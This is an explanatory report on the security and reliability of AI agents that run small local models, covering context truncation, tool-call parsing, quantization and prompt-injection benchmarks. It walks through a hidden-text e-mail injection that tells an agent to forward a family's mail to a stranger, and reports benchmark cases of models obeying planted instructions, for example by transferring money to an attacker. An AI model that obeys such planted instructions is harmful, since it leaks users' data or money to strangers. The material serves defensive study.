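# Security and reliability of AI agents that run small local models on personal devices

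## The parts of a local agent and what each is trusted to do

A local AI agent is a language model that runs on a person's own computer or phone, connected to software that lets it open files, read e-mail, browse the web, run programs, and send messages. The model only produces text. The software turns some of that text into actions and returns the results to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Such an agent is secure if strangers cannot steer its actions, and reliable if it does what its user asked without breaking anything. Security and reliability overlap because the same destructive command can come from an attacker's trick or from the model's own mistake.

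Most people who run a model at home run a small open-weight model, which has up to about 12 billion trained parameters that anyone can download.

### The parts

The weights are a file, usually several gigabytes in size, that holds the model's parameters. The file does nothing by itself. A program uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word, based on the tokens so far. It generates text by choosing one token, appending it to the sequence and repeating the calculation.

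An inference server, the program that loads the weights into memory and answers requests, does that arithmetic. Common ones are Ollama, llama.cpp, LM Studio and vLLM. A request arrives as a list of messages with labels such as "system", "user" and "tool". The server joins them into one token sequence using the chat template, a format shipped with the model that marks the source of each message. The user trusts the server to build this sequence correctly and to answer only the programs that should have access to it.

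The harness is the program that runs the agent's loop. It builds the prompt, calls the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and feeds back the results. Each available action is a tool, with a name, a description and a set of parameters. The harness also contains the permission gate, the code that decides whether an action runs, fails or goes to the user for approval. Some agents also have a sandbox, an environment that limits what running code can read, change and contact.

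The gate inspects a request before it runs. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that once the request has started another program, the harness can no longer see or control what that program does. Only limits imposed by the operating system, such as the sandbox, still apply to that program.

The model deserves the least trust of all these parts. OpenClaw's maintainers, who develop the best-known harness, advise users to decide first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and to assume that someone can still manipulate the model. They describe instructions in the system prompt (the text that a harness's developers put before every conversation) as soft guidance, so hard limits have to come from the code around the model.

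### One turn of the loop

An example laptop has a graphics card with 8 GB of memory and runs a 4-billion-parameter model served by Ollama. This is an ordinary choice. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* recommends Qwen 3.5 4B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, for cards with 6 to 8 GB. The harness has five tools, which let it read e-mail, fetch web pages, edit files, run shell commands (typed commands that can start any program on the machine) and send messages.

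OpenClaw's announcement of its version 2.0 describes a typical job for such a setup: watch the inbox for e-mails from the children's school and send the parent a Telegram message when homework is due. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, break an agent's loop into six steps, two of them optional. On the laptop, one turn runs roughly like this:

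1. The parent types the request. The harness places it after the system prompt and the descriptions of the five tools, and sends everything to Ollama.
2. Ollama applies the chat template and the model starts generating. Some models first write out a stretch of reasoning.
3. The model produces a tool call, a structured piece of text that names the e-mail tool and gives its parameters, such as the sender and a range of dates. Nothing outside the model has changed yet.
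4. The harness parses the tool call and passes it to the permission gate. Reading mail will probably go straight through. A shell command might wait for the parent's approval, depending on the settings.
5. The harness runs the tool. It logs in to the mail account with the parent's stored credentials and downloads, say, three messages.
6. The harness adds the text of those messages to the conversation as a tool result, and sends the whole conversation back to Ollama.

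The model then processes the whole context again from the start and produces either the next tool call, perhaps one that sends the Telegram message, or a final answer. It keeps no record between calls and works only from the text the harness sends each time, so the context grows with every turn and can exceed the model's limit on a long job.

Step 6 matters most for security. Whoever wrote those three e-mails has now written part of the model's input.

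### Why people run agents locally, and with what

People usually run a model locally for privacy, cost and offline use. Private documents don't have to be sent to an AI company for processing. Users pay for hardware and electricity, but not per token. The model also works without an internet connection, although the e-mail and web tools do not. Independence is another attraction, and OpenClaw's developers promote their harness as one that doesn't tie users to any single company or model.

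OpenClaw runs in the background on the user's device and takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project and published it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. By mid-February 2026, he had joined OpenAI and the project had passed to an open source foundation, according to the technical publisher O'Reilly. By August 26, 2026, OpenClaw's code repository had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, which calls it the fastest-growing project in the site's history.

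Starring a project only bookmarks it and takes one click. Downloads are a slightly better measure of use. The security company Snyk counted about 1.6 million a week for the OpenClaw package in spring 2026, but automated updates and repeat installations inflate such totals. Interest has also fallen since its peak, which Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, places in March 2026.

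Its main rival is Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, which keeps memories across sessions and comes with more than 40 tools. NVIDIA's *Hermes Unlocks Self-Improving AI Agents* describes it as optimized for always-on local use. OpenRouter's *Hermes Agent* ranks it first in the world by daily use and reports 56.8 trillion tokens since March 2026. OpenRouter relays requests to models on other companies' servers, so that figure excludes tokens that Hermes users generated on their own devices.

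Programmers often prefer harnesses that run in a terminal, and several of these also accept a local model. Amplifying's tracker, *Coding Agents*, lists about 1.5 million weekly package downloads for opencode, 1.1 million for Pi, 84,000 for Qwen Code and 65,000 for Cline, but notes that these are not counts of active users. None of the figures for any harness separates people who run a small local model from people who connect the same program to a large hosted one, so it is unknown how many users have a setup like the laptop's.

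### What changes when the model moves onto the laptop

A fully hosted agent runs both its model and its tools on a provider's servers. Many people instead run a harness on their own machine that calls a hosted model. Moving the model onto the laptop as well changes several things.

OpenClaw's security documentation warns that smaller models are generally easier to hijack and more prone to misuse tools, and tells users not to run them in agents that have tools or read untrusted content. Yet NVIDIA's installation guide, which covers OpenClaw, pairs a card like the laptop's with a model of only 4 billion parameters. OpenClaw advises people who use small models anyway to sandbox every session and turn off web search, page fetching and the browser unless they tightly control what comes in. On the laptop, that would remove the web tool but leave the inbox, which anyone with the address can write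 to.

A company that hosts a model can screen requests and responses and clean incoming text before the model processes it. Local models come without those safety filters, as OpenClaw's guide to local models notes, so any screening has to happen in the harness or the inference server.

The card has only 8 GB of memory, and a model with four billion parameters fills it at 16 bits per parameter. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, the model takes about 2 GB, and the conversation shares the rest with everything else the card is doing. NVIDIA's guide recommends room for at least 32,000 tokens of context, and OpenClaw's *Common recipes* gives 32,768 as the standard setting with Ollama. The system prompt, the tool descriptions and every e-mail the agent opens must all fit in that context.

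A local agent runs on the user's own laptop, which holds years of files, saved passwords, and a browser already logged in to the bank. A programmer's laptop also holds the keys to other computers. A hosted agent typically starts in a fresh environment with only the accounts its user has connected. NVIDIA's security team observes that agents run commands with the user's own permissions, so a local agent can open whatever the user can unless something blocks it. A local harness that calls a hosted model carries the same risk.

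Local inference reduces that risk less than its reputation for privacy suggests. It keeps prompts off a provider's servers but doesn't restrict what the agent does next. Three of the laptop's five tools are for communicating with the outside world, and a fourth, the shell, can do so if a command requires it. The agent could still e-mail a tax return to a stranger, even if it sends nothing to an AI company.

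The gate and the sandbox are supposed to prevent this, but a user may never have turned them on. According to OpenClaw's documentation from before version 2.0, commands on the user's machine run without approval by default, and sandboxing is optional. The maintainers call running commands without approval a deliberate choice for a single trusted user. When they tightened the defaults by restricting which files the agent could reach, users complained, according to GitHub. Version 2.0, released at the end of August 2026, strengthened sandboxing and approval controls. Franzen judges that it increasingly addresses the concerns about isolation, though "not necessarily by default".

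### Who is trusted

The threat model for a local agent, meaning the assumptions about who might cause harm and how, starts with a trusted user. The laptop's owner may ask for anything, and the agent is not responsible for protecting the machine from its owner. OpenClaw also assumes one trusted operator per installation and does not guarantee isolation between hostile users who share one.

Wang and colleagues class the system prompt and the user's request as trusted, training data and reference databases as partly trusted, and all tool results as untrusted, because the agent does not control the environment those results come from. On a home machine, downloaded weights and add-ons also belong in the partly trusted group, because people choose to install them but usually have no way to inspect them.

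Anyone who can place text where the agent will read it is a potential attacker, including the sender of an e-mail, the owner of a web page, or someone who edits a shared document. They need no password and no access to the laptop. Letting only the owner give the agent orders doesn't help much, because the hostile text arrives inside material that the owner asked it to read.

An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. Willison (2026), for example, quoted Summer Yue, whose agent had lost an original instruction during compaction, the step in which a harness shortens a long conversation to make it fit. An instruction such as "ask me before you delete anything" exists only as text in the context, so it no longer restricts the agent once that text is removed. A filter that searches for malicious content does not help here, but a permission gate that requires approval for every deletion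 does, because it does not depend on the model remembering the instruction.

Under their threat model, OpenClaw's maintainers usually close a report that someone manipulated the model through its input, unless the attack also got past a policy, a login or a sandbox. Users may not expect this, but it is a sensible rule for sorting bug reports, since anyone can manipulate a model sometimes. However, when approvals and the sandbox are both off, hostile text that leads the agent to run a command may not cross any boundary the maintainers recognize.

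### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, someone other than the user puts instructions in text that the model reads as data, and the model acts on them. For example, an email on the laptop that looks like a school newsletter might contain a sentence telling any assistant that processes it to forward other mail to an outside address. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Wang and colleagues also describe a direct form, in which the user is the attacker, but it does not apply when the user is trusted.

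Older software has met a similar problem and largely solved it. A well-written program hands a database its command and the customer's name through separate channels, so that even a name spelled like a command remains a name. A language model has one channel. After the chat template has done its work, the system prompt, the parent's request and the newsletter form a single sequence of tokens, and the model calculates

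P(next token | all the tokens so far).

Every token enters that calculation in the same way, including the markers that show where the newsletter begins and ends. Training can teach a model to give more weight to text that follows a "system" marker and less to text that follows a "tool" marker. This helps, but it only creates a tendency, which a well-placed or well-worded sentence can outweigh. The model has no equivalent of an operating system's file permissions, which deny access however persuasive the request is. Wang and colleagues describe hostile text as competing with the system prompt for the model's attention and drawing weight away from it.

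Whether a sentence in an e-mail is a legitimate instruction depends on what the user wanted, so the agent cannot judge it by wording alone. The parent wants the school's e-mails to influence whether the agent sends a message, what it puts in the message and which date it mentions. If the parent had asked the agent to do whatever the permission slip requires, the agent should follow the instructions in the slip. Having the model ignore every instruction in a tool result would therefore work only some of the time. Wang and colleagues found that many defenses look effective on existing tests because they suppress what the agent reads from its surroundings, and that the same defenses fail on tasks where the agent has to act on that information.

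## Context limits, tool-call formats and compression: how small models fail inside a harness

A local agent can fail even when its input contains no hostile text. On the example laptop, it might lose the parent's request halfway through the inbox, or print a tool call on the screen without carrying it out. Sometimes the 4-billion-parameter model is too weak for the job, but users may also blame the model when the cause is an inference server setting that takes a minute to change.

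### Why the default context is so short

According to Ollama's *Context length* page, the default context length depends on the graphics card's memory: 4k tokens below 24 GiB, 32k from 24 to 48 GiB, and 256k from 48 GiB up. Ollama recommends at least 64,000 tokens for agents, web search and coding tools. The laptop, with its 8 GB card, therefore starts with about a sixteenth of that minimum.

Longer contexts need more memory because of how a language model looks back over its input. For each token, every layer of the model calculates keys and values, lists of numbers that later tokens use to find and retrieve information from that token. The server saves them in the key-value cache, since recalculating them for every new token would be very slow. The size of the cache in bytes is

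2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens.

For each token, the server stores a key and a value from every key-value head in every layer. Each key or value is a list of numbers, and the head size is the length of that list. Meta's widely used Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and a head size of 128. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, each token takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB, where the first 2 counts the key and the value.

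| Tokens in context | Cache at 16 bits | Cache at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.5 GiB | about 0.25 GiB |
| 32,768 | 4 GiB | about 2 GiB |
| 64,000 | 7.8 GiB | about 3.9 GiB |

This model's weights take roughly another 4 GB when compressed to 4 bits each. An 8 GB card therefore can't fit a 64,000-token context if the cache is stored at 16 bits, and even a 32,768-token context leaves almost no room for anything else.

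The formula agrees well with one developer's observations. tkamucheka's *Optimizing Local LLM Context for Agentic Coding with Ollama and OpenCode* reports that Qwen3 14B takes about 9 GB on disk and about 16 GB of graphics memory with 40,960 tokens of context. The model has 40 layers and otherwise the same dimensions as Llama-3.1-8B, so its cache should take 6.7 GB, nearly all of the roughly 7 GB difference.

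Some newer models need less memory for context because most of their layers use only a short stretch of recent text. In an example from Ollama's documentation, Google's Gemma 3 runs with a 65,536-token context in 6.6 GB, including weights. If a model doesn't fit on the graphics card, Ollama can move part of it to the computer's main memory and processor, but this slows generation and Ollama advises against it.

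Storing the cache at lower precision is another option. Ollama describes the loss at 8 bits as usually unnoticeable. At 4 bits, the cache shrinks to about a quarter of its original size, with a small to medium loss that may be more noticeable in the long contexts that compression is meant to support. Parallel requests multiply the memory needed, so a second agent on the same server can use up the savings.

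OpenClaw usually runs with a 32,768-token context on Ollama, which is half what Ollama recommends but eight times its default for graphics cards with little memory. Docker's *How to solve the context size issues with context packing* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter coding model became much slower on the author's machine as the context approached 16,384 tokens, half OpenClaw's usual size. It also warns that smaller models have more trouble staying focused in a long context.

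### What the server drops

Tool descriptions alone can overfill a short context. If each one took 150 tokens, a harness with 40 tools would fill 6,000 tokens before the user typed anything, well over Ollama's 4,096.

A server can refuse a prompt that is too long. The llama.cpp server does this with an HTTP 400 error, which *server : return HTTP 400 if prompt exceeds context length* introduced to match other inference engines. In Docker's example, the error message reports a request of 8,860 tokens and a context size of 8,192. The harness can then detect that it has to shorten the prompt.

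When a prompt is too long, Ollama has traditionally cut it to fit and carried on. In the source code of version 0.5.13, from early 2025, the server always keeps the latest message. It then adds older messages one at a time, along with any system messages that come before them, and stops when the total exceeds the limit. It discards the remaining messages, except for system messages.

According to a comment in the code, system messages are always kept, but the server discards the message that pushes the total over the limit, even if it is a system message. If a conversation consists of a system prompt and one long question, the model could receive only the question. A December 2024 log in the forum thread *Ollama chat responds with information about similarly named people from the internet* fits this pattern. Someone had asked a genealogy program when a relative was born. After truncation,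 the prompt contained only that question, so the model had no family records to answer from.

The system prompt tends to stay in the context because a typical agent conversation has many later messages that can be dropped first. The user's original request is usually the oldest of these, so it is among the first to be dropped.

If the prompt is still too long, a second cut can remove tokens instead of whole messages. A log from October 2025 in *Ollama truncating input prompt context size* shows a prompt cut from 4,339 tokens to 4,096, with a setting that protected only the first 4. Such a cut removes 243 tokens from near the beginning, where the system prompt normally sits. The user complained that the model had lost its instructions and was making things up. They had set a limit of 8,192 tokens in their chat application, but Ollama was still using 4,096. tkamucheka had the same problem with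 the coding harness OpenCode, whose context setting only controls when it starts to shorten the conversation, so the server's limit has to be set separately.

Ollama writes warnings to the server's log, as the logs above show, though version 0.5.13 recorded dropped messages only in debug mode. tkamucheka saw a warning after starting the server by hand in a terminal, but it appeared next to a status code reporting success, so a harness that checks only the status code would miss the problem. theorydelta's *Ollama disables tool calling silently in two independent ways by default* (2026) claims that Ollama gives no warning, but that page is anonymous and gives a default context of 2,048 tokens, which contradicts Ollama's documentation.

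Newer versions of Ollama give harnesses more control. By December 2025, according to Ollama's *api* (2025), chat requests had a "truncate" field for prompts that are too long on arrival and a "shift" field for conversations that reach the limit during generation. OpenClaw's *Ollama advanced configuration* says the harness turns both off for local models so that the server rejects an overlong prompt. OpenClaw then summarizes the conversation and tries again, or reports the failure. OpenClaw verified this behavior with Ollama 0.33.3 and cautions that older servers may ignore the fields.

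This protection covers only Ollama's native interface. Many harnesses connect through OpenAI-compatible interfaces instead. One of these, /v1/responses, stopped truncating silently by default only in version 0.40.16, on November 9, 2026, according to Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026). Developers could also easily miss the native fields, because Ollama's API reference doesn't list them in the chat request. But each reply includes the number of tokens in the prompt, so a harness can compare that number with its own estimate and stop if too much is missing.

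### Lost instructions and lost refusals

Truncation can remove a safety rule, just as compaction removed Summer Yue's instruction, and the agent still has all its tools afterward.

Earlier refusals matter for a similar reason. If the model declined to send a file to an unknown address, or the parent rejected the call at the permission gate, having that decision in the conversation makes another attempt less likely. Once it drops out, the model considers the request afresh, and a model that refuses nine times out of ten will eventually agree if the request is repeated. A refusal can also stay in the conversation but lose its structure. According to Releasebot, Ollama's /v1/responses interface flattened some earlier content, including the model's own refusals, until version 0.40.14 in November 2026.

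A long newsletter or web page can accidentally push the user's rules out of the context. An attacker can also cause this deliberately, with long text that contains no instructions for a filter to find. Harnesses can limit the damage by capping the length of each tool result and reinserting the user's standing rules on every turn.

Summarizing a conversation is better than cutting it blindly, but a model has to judge what to keep. In Docker's demonstration, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reduced a conversation from an estimated 4,886 tokens to 153. The summary recorded that the user had asked for a web server in Go and then in Java. That was enough to continue the chat, but a summary 3% as long as the original might well omit a passing remark about which folder to leave alone. Docker's program kept its system instructions outside the text it summarized, and a harness can do the same with permissions.

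### How text becomes a tool call

The model produces only text, so the server has to recognize a tool call within it. The harness first sends a description of each tool as a JSON schema, a standard format for specifying the fields in a piece of data and their types. The chat template writes these descriptions into the prompt in the format the model saw during training. To call a tool, the model generates an opening marker, the tool's name and arguments, and a closing marker. A parser in the server looks for the markers, converts the text between them into structured data and passes it to the harness separately from the model's ordinary reply. A hostile tool result can contain forged markers, which is a separate security problem.

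Some model families write tool-call arguments as JSON and others use XML-like tags, so the template and the parser both have to match the model. If the template is wrong, the tool descriptions reach the model in an unfamiliar form, and it may describe what it would do instead of calling the tool. If the parser is wrong, the model writes a valid call but the server delivers it as ordinary text. The harness treats that text as the final answer and ends the job. On the laptop, the parent would see a line of code in the chat and receive no homework reminder.

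Ollama's API reports which renderer and parser a model uses and where its prompt format comes from. This is worth checking before editing the template packaged with the model, because that template has no effect when Ollama uses one of its built-in renderers.

Streaming also makes tool calls harder to detect, because the server sends the reply in pieces and the parser must decide whether a few characters are the start of a tool call or just punctuation. Ollama added streaming for models with tools in version 0.8.0, released in May 2025, according to the forum post *Ollama Now Supports Streaming Text Responses with Tools*. OpenClaw still warns that tool calling is unreliable through Ollama's OpenAI-compatible interface and may not work together with streaming, while the native interface handles both. theorydelta claims that streaming makes Ollama lose every tool call, but the only independent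 confirmation is one bug report from an OpenClaw user, so OpenClaw's narrower warning is more credible. Users can avoid the problem by using the native interface or turning streaming off.

Smaller incompatibilities can garble a call without losing it. Before version 0.40.17, in November 2026, Ollama dropped parts of a tool's schema that it didn't support, so a model might not have seen restrictions the tool's author had written. Before version 0.40.14, its OpenAI-compatible interfaces also replaced the temperature packaged with the model with 1.0 unless the harness specified another value. A higher temperature makes the model pick less likely tokens more often, which can introduce errors into text that must be exact, such as a file path.

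Errors can also occur partway through a streamed reply. Ollama then sends an error message in the stream, but the status code still indicates success because the reply has already begun. A harness that doesn't check the stream for errors may treat a partial reply as complete.

### What a grammar can repair

Constrained decoding prevents malformed calls at the source. The server compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which texts are valid. Before each token, it works out which tokens could continue a valid text, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest:

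P′(token) = P(token) / (sum of P over all allowed tokens), if the grammar allows the token, and 0 otherwise.

Constraining the model's output with a grammar prevents it from omitting a closing bracket, adding a field that isn't in the schema or putting a word where the schema requires a number. If the grammar lists the tool names, the model also can't call a tool that doesn't exist. llama.cpp supports such grammars directly, and Ollama accepts a JSON schema as the format for a reply. These constraints are particularly useful for small models, whose tool calls often have a recognizable purpose but contain syntax errors.

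The grammar can't check whether a call matches the user's intentions. If a schema requires a message's recipient to be a string, the parent's address and a stranger's address both satisfy it. The grammar also can't repair a tool description that the template garbled before generation began, or guarantee a complete call when the reply hits its length limit.

Strict grammars can even hide errors. When it is unclear which file the user means, a model might otherwise output a clarifying question, but a grammar that permits only tool calls forces it to fill in a path. If that path is wrong, the result is a valid request to edit the wrong file, with no visible error. A good grammar therefore allows plain-text answers and restricts arguments where possible, for instance to a fixed list of family contacts.

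### What compression costs

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. In a simple version, the software divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block a scale s. It then replaces each weight w with a whole number q chosen so that s × q is as close to w as possible. Four bits allow only 16 different values of q, so most weights change slightly.

The rounding shifts the probability of every token. The most likely token usually stays the same, but when two candidates are nearly tied, such as two digits in a date or two similar tool names, the rounding can change which one is more likely.

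In *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how compression affects agents by testing 15 models, from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma upward, on 12 tasks. Compressing the models to 4 bits lowered performance on tool use and workflow planning by only 1% to 3%, but lowered accuracy on real-world application tasks by 10% to 15%. A user who tries a compressed model on a few single calls could easily miss the larger loss on application tasks.

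Compression seems to hurt instruction following more than general knowledge, and agents rely on instruction following whenever a user sets a condition. *Exploring the Trade-Offs* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared quantized models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters on 13 datasets. A quantized large model generally outperformed a smaller one at full precision, but quantized models often struggled to follow instructions and detect hallucinations. Small models sometimes lost a lot of accuracy at 4 bits, while the accuracy of models with about 70 billion parameters stayed stable.

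This makes the usual advice for laptops, to run the largest model that fits, less certain. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up about the same space as a 4-billion-parameter model at 8 bits. The larger one probably contains more knowledge, but it isn't clear which will more reliably follow an instruction to ask before deleting. Both studies also used older models than people install now, so testing both models on the actual job is more informative than either study's average.

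### Small errors over a long job

*TinyLLM* (Haque, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested small models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that checks whether a model picks the right function and fills in the right arguments. The tasks include single calls, several calls at once, exchanges over several turns, and cases where no function is suitable and the model should make no call. Models with 1 to 3 billion parameters did much better than those below 1 billion. A combination of training methods gave the best results, 65.74% overall and 55.62% on the multi-turn tasks.

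Those models are smaller than the laptop's, and newer models of the same size are probably better. Still, the scores suggest that the smallest models are a poor choice for unsupervised work, even after training for tool use.

Even a low error rate per call can make a long job likely to fail. Suppose a model gets 97% of its tool calls right, a job needs 20 calls, and errors are independent and never corrected. The whole job then has a 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, chance of success. If compression lowers the rate per call to 95%, that chance falls to 36%. This may partly explain why Dong and colleagues found small losses in tool use but larger ones in applications. To finish 95% of such jobs, the model would need to get about 99.7% of its calls right.

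Real errors are not independent. Once the user's request has fallen out of the context, every later call is likely to be wrong, and retrying will not restore the request. Many other errors are harmless because the model can recover from them, for example by looking elsewhere when a file doesn't exist.

### How harnesses recover

Harnesses improve these odds mainly by catching errors before they take effect. The harness checks each call against the tool's schema. If a call fails, the harness returns a specific message as the tool result, such as "the field 'date' is missing", and the model tries again. Suppose three in every hundred calls contain an error, the check catches two of them, and a single retry works 97% of the time. The failure rate per call then drops from 3% to about 1.06%, and the chance of completing all 20 calls rises from 54% to 81%. The remaining failures are mostly calls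 that fit the schema but have the wrong content, which a schema check can't detect.

Retrying a tool call is safe if the call never ran, but riskier if the tool ran and only the reply got lost, because the retry might send a message or pay a bill a second time. A well-designed harness retries reads freely but checks whether an action with consequences has already happened before repeating it. It also needs a limit on attempts, since small models can get stuck. When run with too short a context, tkamucheka's agent kept repeating the same suggestion and replied that it had received no task.

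Offering fewer tools also helps, because each description takes up context and each extra tool is another one the model could pick by mistake. theorydelta claims that Qwen3-Coder switches from JSON to XML when it has more than five or six tools, which would break a parser that expects only JSON. The evidence for that exact threshold is thin, and Qwen3-Coder, with 30 billion parameters, is not especially small, but keeping the list short is easy. Some harnesses now load tool descriptions only when the model needs them, and Ollama added support for this in its integration with Anthropic's Claude Code in November 2026.

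The homework reminder needs only two of the laptop's five tools, one to read e-mail and one to send messages. Switching off the other three shortens the prompt and gives the model fewer ways to go wrong. It also means the agent can't delete a folder, even if the model misreads a request.

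## Prompt injection through tool results, and how often small models obey it

An attacker needs no special access to the laptop to send the fake school newsletter, which includes a request to forward the family's mail to a stranger. The attacker can hide the request from the parent by using white type on a white background, which the model can still read.

### One hostile e-mail, step by step

When the parent asks whether any homework is due, the newsletter and its hidden request enter the context as a tool result. The model's next tool call sends the parent a reminder, unless the model obeys the hidden request and sends the family's messages to the stranger instead. Either call is valid, so only the permission gate can still stop the family's messages from being sent.

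The parent may not notice the attack, because the model can contact the stranger and then return to the homework and send the reminder as usual. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) planted instructions in files, command output and other text that agents come across while working in a shell. OpenAI's GPT-5 often treated these instructions as a legitimate preliminary step. Attacks succeeded in 26.3% of its runs, yet it finished the user's task in 94.3% of all attacked runs.

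Small models seem to represent the difference between instructions and data. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B the same command either as a request to carry out or as a note to summarize, then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. Given one request and one note, the classifiers picked out the request about 92% of the time, even when formatting cues pointed the wrong way. But in Qwen, the distinction was readable in layers well before those where it had much influence on the choice of tool. Altering it in the early and middle layers never changed the choice, while altering it in later layers changed 82% to 98% of choices. A model can therefore contain the information that a command is only data and still act on it.

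### How AgentDojo and InjecAgent score an attack

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, simulates four settings for an agent: an office workspace (mail, calendar and files), a Slack team chat, a bank account and a travel agency. Together they offer 74 tools and 97 user tasks. The benchmark pairs user tasks with attackers' goals and puts the attacker's text in data that the tools return, such as an e-mail or the subject line of a bank transfer. After each run, a program inspects the simulated environment. An attack on the bank account counts as successful only if the money has moved, so a model that discusses the attacker's request without acting on it counts as having resisted.

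*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) reports three measures from this benchmark. Benign utility is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share it completes across 949 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal. The attack success rate covers only 929 of those pairs, because in the other 20 the attacker's goal is just a sentence in the agent's final answer, which needs no tool call. In one of the paper's banking runs, the user's request called for a password change, and an undefended Qwen3-8B sent money to the attacker.

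InjecAgent, also from 2024, is simpler. It shows the model a simulated tool result that contains an injection and tests only the model's next step. This measures whether the model obeys the injection, but not whether it could complete a longer attack.

Attack success rates can differ widely between InjecAgent and AgentDojo. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained an automated attacker and ran it on both. A single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5-nano succeeded 95% of the time on InjecAgent and 24% on AgentDojo, where the model also had to pick the right tool and fill in details such as the exact amount of a transfer.

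### Are smaller models easier to hijack?

OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* repeats the warning that small models are more vulnerable to prompt injection, and lists attack success rates for individual models. Those rates come from a public competition in which the smallest model of known size had 70 billion parameters, so they can't show whether the warning holds for models small enough to run on a laptop.

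Xu and colleagues tested models that fit on a personal device. They ran 15 open-weight models on AgentDojo, 13 of them with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, using one fixed attack template and no defense. The table gives their results for three model families. The number in each model's name is its approximate size in billions of parameters. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the attack success rate divided by benign utility.

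| Model | Benign utility | Successful attacks out of 929 | Attack success rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.5% | 63 | 6.8% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.0% | 115 | 12.4% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.4% | 181 | 19.5% | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.0% | 278 | 29.9% | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 38.1% | 6 | 0.6% | 0.02 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 49.5% | 75 | 8.1% | 0.16 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 81.4% | 357 | 38.4% | 0.47 |
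| Qwen3.5-4B | 90.7% | 191 | 20.6% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.8% | 114 | 12.3% | 0.13 |

In the Qwen3 and Gemma-4 families, attacks succeeded more often against larger models, the opposite of what OpenClaw warns. This is probably because a model has to be competent to carry out an attack. Qwen3-1.7B completes fewer than one in five of its user's tasks, so it probably fails many of the attacker's too.

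The ratio corrects only crudely for competence, since an attacker's goal may take fewer steps than a user's task. For Qwen3, it stays between 0.38 and 0.45 across a nearly twentyfold range of sizes, so most of the rise in successful attacks in that family seems to come from greater ability rather than greater obedience. Gemma-4's ratio climbs from 0.02 to 0.47, so its larger models seem more inclined to follow planted instructions as well as better at carrying them out. Both Qwen3.5 models complete more than 90% of their tasks, so competence hardly limits either of them, and the larger one is safer.

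The example laptop runs Qwen3.5-4B, which obeyed the attacker in about one run in five. It completed five times as many user tasks as Qwen3-1.7B and three times as many attacks. Xu and colleagues tested the models with reasoning switched off, and the laptop's copy has compressed weights, so that copy could obey attackers more or less often than the tested model did.

### Injections on real web pages

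Researchers write most of the attacks used in benchmarks, but Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for injections that other people had put on the web. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for about 4,000 telltale phrases and checked the matches. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million. The true figure is probably higher, because the search could miss injections that were disguised or written in languages other than English. The search also didn't cover private e-mail.

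About 80% of these injections came from the sites' own operators. Many are protests or traps for bots. The most common template asks the model to return random numbers, and some job advertisements ask AI applicants to identify themselves. Others try to promote a product or a job candidate, and a few ask for passwords or keys. Visitors would rarely see the text, because most of it is in parts of the page that browsers don't display or uses tricks such as tiny or low-contrast type.

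Khodayari and colleagues then asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 of these injections, with each page in four formats. This time the small models did worst. The three models with up to 8 billion parameters followed the injection in 4.2% of trials, compared with 1.2% for large open models and 0.6% for both medium-sized and closed models. The small models also pointed out the injection in only 4.8% of trials, compared with 25.1% for closed models. In six trials, a model identified the malicious instruction but followed it anyway.

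Page format mattered as much as model size. When the researchers reduced a page to plain text, injections succeeded 3.9% of the time on average across all models, and 8.0% for small models. When the page kept its HTML code, the average was 1.1%, probably because the code shows that the instruction is in a comment or a hidden element, whereas in plain text it looks like the rest of the article.

Giving a small model the HTML is not an easy fix, because the code is much longer. About 20% of the HTML trials failed, mostly because the page exceeded the model's context window, and small models failed most often. So part of the lower injection success rate comes from trials in which the model couldn't process the whole page. A snapshot of the page as the browser renders it seems a better compromise for a laptop, with a 1.1% injection success rate and 3.5% of trials failing.

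### Why the measurements disagree

An attack on an agent has to succeed twice:

attack success rate = P(the model obeys) × P(it carries out the attack, given that it obeys).

On AgentDojo, a weak model can obey injections often and still have a low attack success rate, because it may fail to complete the attacks it attempts. A model that obeyed 60% of injections but completed only a fifth of those attacks would have an attack success rate of 12%. In the web study, every model could complete the injected task almost every time it tried, because printing random numbers takes no skill. That test comes closer to measuring obedience alone, and small models obeyed more often.

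Nguyen and colleagues' results fall between the two. In their benchmark, the agent issues one shell command per turn, and some attacks need only one command. Llama-3.2-3B completed only 17.5% of its ordinary tasks, yet a model acting as judge rated 29.9% of its attacked runs as compromised, counting any run in which the injection influenced the agent's actions. Automatic checks found concrete damage, such as a changed credential, in 16.2% of the runs, so the model may often have started attacks it couldn't finish.

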